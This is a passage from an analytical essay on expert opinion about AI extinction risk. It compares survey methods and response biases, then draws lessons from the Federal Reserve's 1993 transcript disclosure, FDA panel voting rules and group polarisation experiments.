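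Four surveys conducted between 2023 and 2025 give detailed results. Katja Grace has run the best-known series since 2016 and answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran the largest survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a much smaller group about the reasons for their views. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted specialists in AI risk over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a project of MIT and the University of Queensland.

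| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of recent AI preprints | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
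| Field, published 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought such risks overstated |
| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries | 20% of tracked invitations | Probability of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

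### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Journalists and campaigners can pick whichever of these numbers suits them. The UCL result seems to show that researchers hardly think about extinction, while the AI Impacts result seems to show that half of them put the probability of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

The same person could easily have given both answers. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy or permanently subjugate humanity, and be nearly certain that AI will fill the next election with fake videos. She would tell UCL that misinformation worries her most and would give AI Impacts an estimate of 5%. If every researcher were like her, nobody would name existential risk in the UCL survey, and the median in the AI Impacts survey would still be 5%.

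No single worry dominated the UCL survey. The researchers read 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. The most common category, malicious use, covered only 10.6% of answers, while bias covered 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. The 3.4% for extinction probably doesn't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about it, since the same reasoning would imply that they are unconcerned about privacy, which seems wrong.

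The categories also split up answers that belong together here. "Alignment and control" had 4.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%, and AI Impacts' question partly covers both. Added to existential risk, they come to at most 8.4%, roughly the share for misinformation. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. She also found that people who worried about misuse rarely described the use they had in mind. The AI leaders who told Axios that they feared an engineered pathogen would probably have been counted under malicious use, in the same category as people worried about spam.

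Even so, 8.4% is a small minority, and UCL's main conclusion still holds. When asked an open question, most researchers think first of harms that people will cause with AI in the near future.

Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch within one survey. They asked specialists how severe each risk was likely to be and which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but only twentieth for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since all the specialists chose three concerns but rated severity only for risks they knew about. Still, the mismatch suggests that asking experts what worries them is a poor way to find out how severe they think a risk is.

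Researchers can also expect great benefits from AI while fearing disaster. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and benefits. A person in that group might sound enthusiastic in one interview and pessimistic in the next without hiding anything.

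### The quarrel over wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could add to alarm. Van Erven objected to the subject itself. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and leaves them no room to describe the danger in their own terms.

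Grace replies that the survey focused less on extinction than this suggests. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the word "extinction" appeared. Her team had tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. It also used three versions of the main extinction question, assigned at random, and a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The 2023 medians were 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other.

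The exception, 10%, came from the version about humanity's "inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is one of several ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. The risk from one cause can't be higher than the risk from all causes combined, so the extra five points presumably came from the wording. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

AI Impacts discusses a different study that found a much bigger wording effect. Researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Grace points out that this result is a one-off as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0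 or 1, not to 5. Her second point addresses rounding, but people may also say "5%" to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the number adds little to the words.

Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that many respondents may have been picturing something other than everyone dying, so a headline about a "5% risk of extinction" overstates what they said. She defends the survey only as evidence against the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about this. The survey shows that claim is false, even if the critics' objections to the numbers are right.

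The median was also 5% in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and Grace's team published that result. According to Field, about 40% of respondents in AI Impacts' research gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Hubinger's "above 10%" in September 2026 referred to a much shorter period, but a reader of the survey would not have been surprised to hear a double-digit figure from an AI researcher.

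### The people who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted answered the 2023 survey, so responses from the other 85% could have changed the results. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If only 30% of the nonrespondents would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted would be 33%.

The UCL survey has a larger gap, and the published rates make it look smaller than it is. UCL's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the final analysis used 4%, the figure Grace cites against it. In Grace's survey, 14% reached the last question. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in its questions probably answered more often. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that neither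 worried nor dismissive researchers would know what the survey would ask.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Activists can't have produced that number, since only 10.3% of the whole sample reported a particular interest in the topic. Very few people quit after seeing the questions, as about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. People like Dietterich, who stay away out of disapproval, are harder to count. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, and two of them gave reasons of this kind.

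This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it weakens the idea that researchers are hiding a conviction. Much of the 5% comes from people who may have discussed the matter casually a few times, and they are unlikely to have been suppressing a view about it. People who had thought about it a great deal would be the most likely to hold back in public, and their answers were similar or somewhat higher.

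A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people attending an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event began, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The attendees were a different kind of group and answered two years later, so selection is only part of the explanation. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about any poll of people who chose to attend an event.

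### Concerned, and also tired of hearing about it

Field's survey comes closest to finding that most respondents take catastrophic risk seriously. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

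Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. A person can consistently hold both views. An engineer may think colleagues ought to take the danger seriously and also that people who talk about it on television exaggerate. That engineer could truthfully join a consensus that "researchers should be concerned" at one meeting and a consensus against "hype" at another.

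The groups differed sharply on whether the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The industry figure is weak evidence against Coxon's account of frightened company staff, because it comes from fewer than 20 people and "industry" covers anyone who does machine learning for a firm, including many who have never worked on a frontier model. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

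Field found that the least worried people also knew least about the arguments. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. He concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but people could also know little about the arguments because they already find the danger implausible and so have little reason to study it.

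### An anonymous discussion in three rounds

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a form of private deliberation in which experts don't meet. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can't defer to a famous colleague because they don't know which comments are hers. Some pressure to conform remains, since each expert sees a chart of where most of the others stand.

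This makes the study unusually well suited to the first two questions of the test, whether people held a view before the discussion and whether they still hold it anonymously afterwards. The team collected first answers in September 2025, showed participants the distribution and the written reasons, and repeated the exercise in October and November. Comparing the September and November answers would show how much of the final result came from the exchange. The article's main text doesn't give that comparison, but the team has published its data, so other researchers may be able to work it out. They would have to allow for the 58 people who did not complete all three rounds. They would also have to allow for the questionnaire's design, since each new round came with a participant's old answers filled in, which makes it easier to leave them unchanged.

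The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no new measures. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. Catastrophe here has the broad definition that Axios cited, with $100 billion in losses as one threshold, and it also covers comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these figures can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction.

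Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their figures for individual risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the researchers never asked for a combined probability, and the risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several headings.

The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. The team reports that estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed sharply, especially for risks with no historical record, including misaligned AI. So three rounds of anonymous exchange among specialists did not produce agreement on the matter that participants in closed meetings most often say they agree about. A day of conversation might have produced more agreement, because people can question one another, but it might also have hidden the disagreement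 in wording everyone could accept.

The participants in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were not typical AI researchers. They included risk managers at banks, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and the article acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their peers. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so as few as 34 people rated some of them. Many participants are also named as co-authors. Their individual answers stayed secret, but people willing to be publicly listed as AI risk experts are probably not those with the most to fear from speaking.

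### More than half for slowing down

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, a policy that AI companies are not following.

However, the majority for "slowing or stopping" includes researchers who want an extra two months of testing before each release as well as those who want a worldwide ban. The earlier UCL survey used different wording. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten researchers in that survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Someone content with the present speed could oppose "as quickly as possible" without wanting to slow down. The difference between four in ten in 2024 and more than half in 2026 therefore can't be read as a trend, although a real shift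 would be unsurprising after the hacking incidents of that summer.

The majority may not have been silent, given how many company employees had signed the July letter. A survey can show that support extends beyond the signatories, but showing that people had hidden their support would also require a record of what they were saying in public.

### Asking researchers about one another

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance directly by including a second-order question, which asks people to predict how others will answer. Suppose 40% of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, but on average they guess that only 15% of their colleagues do. The worried researchers then think their view is much rarer than it is, and a frank meeting could change how they behave without changing anyone's mind about the risk. If the average guess is also 40%, researchers already know how common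 the worry is, and they would learn little about their colleagues' views by talking privately.

The best-known example in AI is the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, which Julian Michael and colleagues ran among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 480 people gave their own opinions on a series of statements and guessed what share of the other respondents would agree. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its possible risks should be a significant priority for the field. A substantial minority, 36%, agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though someone could consider such a catastrophe plausible while putting its probability well below 10%.

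Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on a different question. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Later progress has rather favoured the 17%'s view, but respondents had still badly overestimated how many colleagues shared it, perhaps because it had a few very prominent advocates. This is the error Miller would predict for a large, scattered group. It also shows that researchers can overestimate support for a bold opinion, so campaigners may be wrong about which views belong to a loud minority and which to a silent majority.

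The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a related question. It described several ways AI might progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would eventually choose each as the closest match to what happened. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. The two measures differ because an expert who is sure that progress will be rapid, but expects half of his colleagues to deny it when the time comes, should answer 50%.

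LEAP's question is also about what panellists will say in 2030, so it does not measure what experts believe about one another's opinions today. An updated version of the 2022 survey, with a defined catastrophe and a stated probability, would do that with one extra question per item. But respondents would be predicting their colleagues' answers. If everyone adjusts their answers away from what they believe, and everyone knows it, the predictions will match the answers even though both misrepresent respondents' beliefs.

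### Counting a view that nobody has to admit

Anonymity helps only if people trust it, and an Anthropic researcher who receives a survey link at her work address may wonder who can see her reply, particularly if the form also asks for her employer, rank and country. There is little evidence on how much this matters. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, one commenter noticed that its estimates were higher than most of about 15 earlier ones. He suggested that publicity might have selected for lower figures among estimates that people gave under their own names. He also mentioned chance and the influence of knowing who was running the survey as possible explanations. Staff of one particularly pessimistic institute had also raised the survey's estimates. Because the comparison is between different people, it can't show how much anonymity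 affected the answers.

In a list experiment, respondents don't have to trust researchers with their opinion on the sensitive item, because they report only *how many* statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. The researchers randomly split their sample in half. One half sees three harmless statements, perhaps "I reviewed papers for a conference this year", "I have worked in more than one country" and "I prefer writing code to writing papers". The other half sees the same three and a fourth: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If someone in the second group answers "two", the researchers can't tell whether the fourth statement is one of them.

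Suppose the first group averages 1.6 true statements and the second 2.0. Because respondents were assigned at random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups. The extra 0.4 must therefore come from the fourth statement, which means that about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view.

Suppose also that a separate group of 500 is asked the question directly and 25% say yes. The 15-point gap would be an estimate of how many people conceal the view even in an anonymous survey, which is a form of preference falsification. None of the evidence from September 2026 can provide such an estimate.

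The price is precision. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 29% to 51%. Direct questioning of 500 people has a margin of only about 4 points. The gap between the two methods is then 15 points, give or take 12, which is just enough to conclude that some people were hiding something and nowhere near enough to say how many. Reducing the list experiment's own margin to 5 points would take about 2,500 people in each half, more in total than UCL's whole sample. With Field's 111 respondents the margin would have been about 34 points.

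The method can also fail when all four statements are true of someone, because answering "four" gives the secret away. That person may say "three" instead, so designers try to choose harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person. The sensitive fourth statement may also startle people enough to change how they read the other three.

UCL, AI Impacts, Field and the Delphi team all asked their questions directly, so none of them can show how many respondents held back. A list experiment could also miss the problem because AI experts face pressure in both directions. Hidden high estimates and hidden low ones could cancel out, leaving a gap of zero even if a great many experts misreported their views. The organisers would need to run the experiment separately for each kind of workplace, with thousands of respondents in each, and frontier AI companies may not have enough researchers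 willing to answer.

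## The US central bank committee before and after its transcripts became public

The committee that sets US interest rates had argued in private for years when it learned in 1993 that the public would read what its members said. Privacy's effect on experts is easier to see in a case like this, where the same people spoke under both conditions.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set a target for the federal funds rate, an overnight lending rate that influences what households and firms pay to borrow. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. All 19 speak, but only 12 vote at any one time. Alan Greenspan chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006.

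Committee members, like AI experts, often disagree about what a policy would do. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members who seem more tolerant of inflation often just believe that bringing it down would eliminate more jobs.

### October 1993

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they first typed out nearly everything and kept the transcripts.

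*A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016) describes how the transcripts' existence became known. Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, wanted the Fed to release videotapes of its meetings within as little as 60 days. *The Wall Street Journal* had also been printing accurate reports of decisions weeks before the Fed announced them, and officials suspected leaks. Most members of the Fed's committee learned of the transcripts around the time of a conference call on 15 October 1993. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that Fed officials were still saying on 19 October that no transcripts existed.

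The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally adopted the same rule for new ones. Greenspan and others chose five years because they thought it was the longest delay they could defend under freedom of information law. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The change came from outside the committee and surprised most members, so it was not a response to the way they had been talking. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. Transcripts also exist from both before and after the change, which is very rare for private meetings.

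### How often members disagreed aloud

Greenspan usually opened the policy discussion with a proposal, and the others responded. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members disagreed aloud more often than they voted against him.

Meade's corrected rate of spoken disagreement is 11.8% for voting members and 19.3% for non-voting members, compared with a 7.5% rate of dissent in official votes. She made the correction after two other economists spotted an error, but her abstract still gives the incorrect figure of around 30%.

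*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used these records to compare the years before and after the discovery, and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported the same for disagreement over the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) used Meade's data to count how often voting members voiced disagreement. They left out 1993 and compared 32 meetings on either side of it. Spoken disagreement fell from 48 of 325 recorded opinions (about 15%) to 27 of 320 (about 8%).

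| Voting members | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors who disagreed aloud | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents who disagreed aloud | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors who voted against | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents who voted against | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Total dissenting votes fell by 63% after the transcripts became public, while spoken disagreement fell by 44%. The fall in votes is hard to explain by the theory that publishing transcripts silenced people, because the Fed published the votes in both periods. A member who expects the public to read his reasons may be less willing to cast a dissenting vote, but the drop could also mean that the committee agreed more in the mid-1990s.

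Swank and colleagues argue that policy decisions were no easier in the later period. One piece of their evidence is that the committee changed the interest rate ten times in those years, compared with five in the earlier period. Those counts probably leave out changes made between meetings. Todd lists three cuts in about six weeks around the start of 1991, two of them between meetings.

### Turning speech into numbers

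Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied how members talked as well as whether they agreed. They took 26,645 statements from the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, covering two parts of each meeting. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, usually from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to Greenspan's proposal and to each other, which leaves more room for improvisation.

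Some measures were simple counts of words, statements, questions and numerals. To measure content, Hansen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group is a "topic", and each speech is a mixture of topics. The probability that any given word in speech *d* is the word *v* is

p(d, v) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × β(k, v),

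where θ(d, k) is the share of the speech that belongs to topic *k*, and β(k, v) is the probability of the word within that topic. Suppose a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the words in the inflation topic and 1% in the trade topic. The word should then make up 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8% of the speech. The algorithm works in the other direction, from the words people used to the topics and shares that would best account for them.

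Hansen and colleagues settled on 40 topics and labelled them afterwards. They used Meade's records to find which topics best predicted that a member would ask for a higher or lower rate than Greenspan wanted. This let them use a member's choice of topics to estimate how likely he was to be disagreeing with Greenspan.

The main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were members when the news broke. After the change, the average member spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numerals in the policy discussion, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches, much as Greenspan had predicted. Some of the drop in statements may be an artefact, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

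The estimated chance that a member was disagreeing hardly changed on average. Meade and Stasavage's finding therefore depends somewhat on how one measures disagreement.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues compared new committee members with veterans, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed in the 1990s. Outsiders know little about someone who has just joined the Federal Reserve, so each published remark can affect a newcomer's reputation more than that of a colleague who has served for 20 years. If publicity changes what members say because they care about their reputations, newcomers should change more than veterans. A recession or a new fashion in economics would presumably affect both groups at the same meetings, so comparing them largely removes its effect.

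They estimated

y(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η × E(i, t) + φ × T(t) × E(i, t) + error,

where *y* is some measure of how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, *E* is his years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before. The terms α and δ absorb each member's usual habits and whatever was peculiar to each meeting. The important number is φ, which shows whether experience began to matter differently once members knew that the public would read their words.

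For numerals in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's use of numerals rose by about 4.2 per meeting (20 × 0.21) relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The average before the change was about eight.

The researchers also ran a placebo test on meetings from before the real change, pretending that it had happened in October 1990. The table shows how much newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience, as a percentage of the average before the change. All the results in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is.

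| Measure | Actual change, 1993 | Placebo, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals, economic discussion | +48.1% | +47.5% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | +24.3% | −17.5% |
| Numerals, policy discussion | +77.8% | −27.4% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −33.7% | −18.7% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52.1% | −24.3% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing, policy discussion | +3.5% | −0.1% |

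Newcomers seem to have prepared harder, which economists call the discipline effect. They brought more data and, in the economic discussion, covered topics that their colleagues had not. The rise in numerals in the economic discussion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the placebo estimate is almost the same size, though much less precise. The other measures of preparation moved in opposite directions in the two tests, which is more reassuring.

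In the debate over policy, newcomers also asked far fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. Their estimated chance of disagreeing fell by about three percentage points from about 14%, a drop of roughly a fifth. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics, and they found no significant effect when they used Meade's hand-coded records directly.

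### Did better preparation make up for less candour?

To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics the others took up. They adapted the idea behind PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from important pages. A member scored highly if his topics in the economic discussion reappeared in the policy discussion, especially in the remarks of other influential members. For a second score, they compared his topics in one policy discussion with everyone's topics at the next meeting.

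Newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by 1.8% to 6.7% relative to veterans, depending on the formula for similarity. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

The scores for influence across meetings have another possible explanation. The committee returns to many of the same topics from one meeting to the next, so newcomers who conformed by keeping to those topics could look influential because their remarks resembled what the committee said next time. This explanation fits the scores within meetings less well, since newcomers' remarks on the economy had become less like their colleagues'.

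In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to try to estimate whether members gave better advice. They found that 22% of spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did. After 1993, disagreement with the chair fell from 29% by about ten percentage points among governors, and by about four points among presidents.

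They then built a model in which each member has some private information, a leaning towards higher or lower rates, and a desire to look like an expert. They estimated that publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, with gains in recessions outweighing losses in booms, mainly because members hid their leanings to seem competent and impartial. On this account, some of the disagreement that disappeared was prejudice, and losing it helped the committee. But the researchers had to infer from the model which recommendations were correct, so this evidence is less direct than a record of forecasts and outcomes would be.

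They also found that publicity made regional presidents more responsive to local unemployment. A typical president recommended an interest rate 0.14 points above the committee's decision when local unemployment was three points below the national average, and 0.14 points below the decision when it was just over three points above the average. There was no clear relationship before 1993. The presidents apparently had a local audience in mind as well as a national one.

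A committee can try to get both candour and preparation by dividing its meetings. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee had come to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues approve, because members reading prepared statements have already done their thinking, so publication can't deter them from asking questions. Kevin Warsh had reviewed the Bank's practice in 2014, and Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed.

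### What else could explain the change

The Fed changed several other practices at about the same time. Money and Banking's *FOMC Communication* dates the publication of minutes in their modern form to 1993, and in 1994 the committee began to announce its decisions immediately after meetings. President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, which could explain a more technical style. Hansen and colleagues reduced the effect of these appointments on their results by following the same 19 people. The comparison of newcomers with veterans accounts for changes that affected everyone equally, but it can't rule out a change that happened to affect newcomers more.

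Disagreement may also have moved into private conversations before the meeting. Greenspan had predicted that members would settle their positions one-to-one beforehand. Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who recalled that Greenspan visited governors individually in the week before a meeting. Later, the governors argued more freely among themselves on the Monday before it, without the regional presidents. This fits the much steeper fall in spoken disagreement among governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and could argue with him there.

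But Meyer joined after the change, so his memories can't show that these conversations were new. The conversations also don't explain the whole effect, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they excluded all the governors except Greenspan.

Dissent among the presidents later returned. Lacker (2024) notes that governors' dissenting votes virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, while presidents dissented frequently during and after the recession of 2007 to 2009. They did so even though the Fed would still publish every word, so publicity evidently doesn't stop people from objecting when they disagree strongly enough.

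### Voting in turn and voting at once

Privacy is only one of the rules that affect what experts say to each other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside specialists whether it should approve new drugs and medical devices. Members used to announce their votes one after another, but in 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting out of concern that members were copying earlier voters. Urfalino and Costa (2010) emphasise in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* that the votes remained public. The FDA generally rejects secret ballots for these panels because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

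Even honest experts who don't care about approval can mislead each other by voting in turn. Suppose 11 panellists each have a 70% chance of judging a drug correctly, and each knows this about the others. The first two vote yes. The third thinks the answer is no, but two people of equal ability disagree with her, so she sensibly votes yes. Everyone after her has the same reason to vote yes, whatever they think themselves. The panel votes 11 to 0, but only the first two votes reflected the voters' own judgement.

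If 11 panellists vote in turn, and they follow their own judgement when the earlier votes leave the matter balanced but otherwise copy those votes, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If all 11 vote at once, it will be wrong about 8% of the time. Conformity here means this kind of copying.

Real panels discuss the evidence before voting, so their members should be less likely to herd, meaning to follow earlier votes against their own judgement. Economists who modelled more than 10,000 FDA votes estimated that about half of panellists took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. Unanimous votes became less common after a reform that stopped panellists from seeing each other's votes before casting their own. Most of that drop came through changes in the discussion beforehand, which suggests that people argue differently when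 they know they will have to vote without seeing how others voted.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. RAPS (2013), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported on Broniatowski and Magee's study of split votes on a panel for heart and circulatory devices. Members who spoke later were significantly more likely to be in the minority, whether or not the panel voted simultaneously. Perhaps the early speakers had already won over the others by then.

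Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimated that deliberation makes FDA advisory committees' decisions significantly more accurate, so cutting the discussion short would be a poor remedy. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* recommends that the agency keep the votes and rule out sequential voting.

### What this implies for closed sessions on AI risk

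FOMC members questioned each other more, and probably disagreed more, when they thought nobody outside would read their words. This is some evidence that experts are more candid in closed sessions, but it does not show that privacy produces agreement. The Fed valued a united front, so its members had reason to hide their disagreements. AI experts already disagree in public, and some of them may be hiding agreement, as Coxon claimed.

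People also prepare less for private meetings, which organisers of AI meetings can counter by asking for written estimates and reasons in advance. The FDA's experience is another reason to do this. If a moderator goes round the table asking for each person's probability of catastrophe, the tenth answer is less informative than the first because that person has heard the other nine. Everyone could instead write down a number and reveal it at the same time, even in a meeting under the Chatham House Rule.

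The comparison with the Fed is weaker in other ways. The same 19 people sat on the committee before and after the discovery, so a change in membership can't explain how they changed. The organisers of a closed AI session choose whom to invite, often for a single meeting. FOMC members also meet every six or seven weeks and have to decide something each time, so a member who keeps quiet at one meeting can raise the matter at a later one, while someone at a one-day meeting on AI may never get another chance.

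FOMC members can also expect events to test their judgement. If a member warns of inflation and prices then jump, her colleagues will remember her warning, and five years later the public can read it. This gives her a reason to disagree even when it is uncomfortable. Experts on extinction risk have much less of this incentive. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next decade at 1% and another at 10%. If humanity survives the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 99% probability and the second 90%, so survival will be very weak evidence that the first expert's estimate was better.

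## Discussion in like-minded groups and in balanced ones

If a group of AI experts talks itself into a mistake, the mistake may not become clear for decades. Until then the experts have to rely on one another to catch it, so it matters whether discussion usually corrects errors or makes them worse. Researchers have studied this by surveying people anonymously, letting them talk, and then surveying them again. In one well-known experiment, participants became more extreme. In a much larger series of events, participants also changed their minds but showed no general tendency towards extremes. Nearly all the participants were ordinary citizens discussing politics, and AI experts may behave differently.

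### Boulder and Colorado Springs

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They formed ten groups, usually of six people, with all the members of each group from the same city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples.

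Participants first answered alone and anonymously, then talked in groups for about 15 minutes and tried to agree on a verdict, then answered alone again. People from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and people from Colorado Springs became more conservative on all three. A group can also form a strong view it didn't start with. The Colorado Springs residents were roughly neutral about an international treaty on global warming before the discussion and firmly opposed to it afterward.

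The working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, adds that opinions within each group became more alike while the two cities moved further apart. A participant would have seen agreement grow in her own group, but she could not have seen that groups in the other city were converging on the opposite answer. People who report that nearly everyone at a closed meeting on AI agreed are in the same position.

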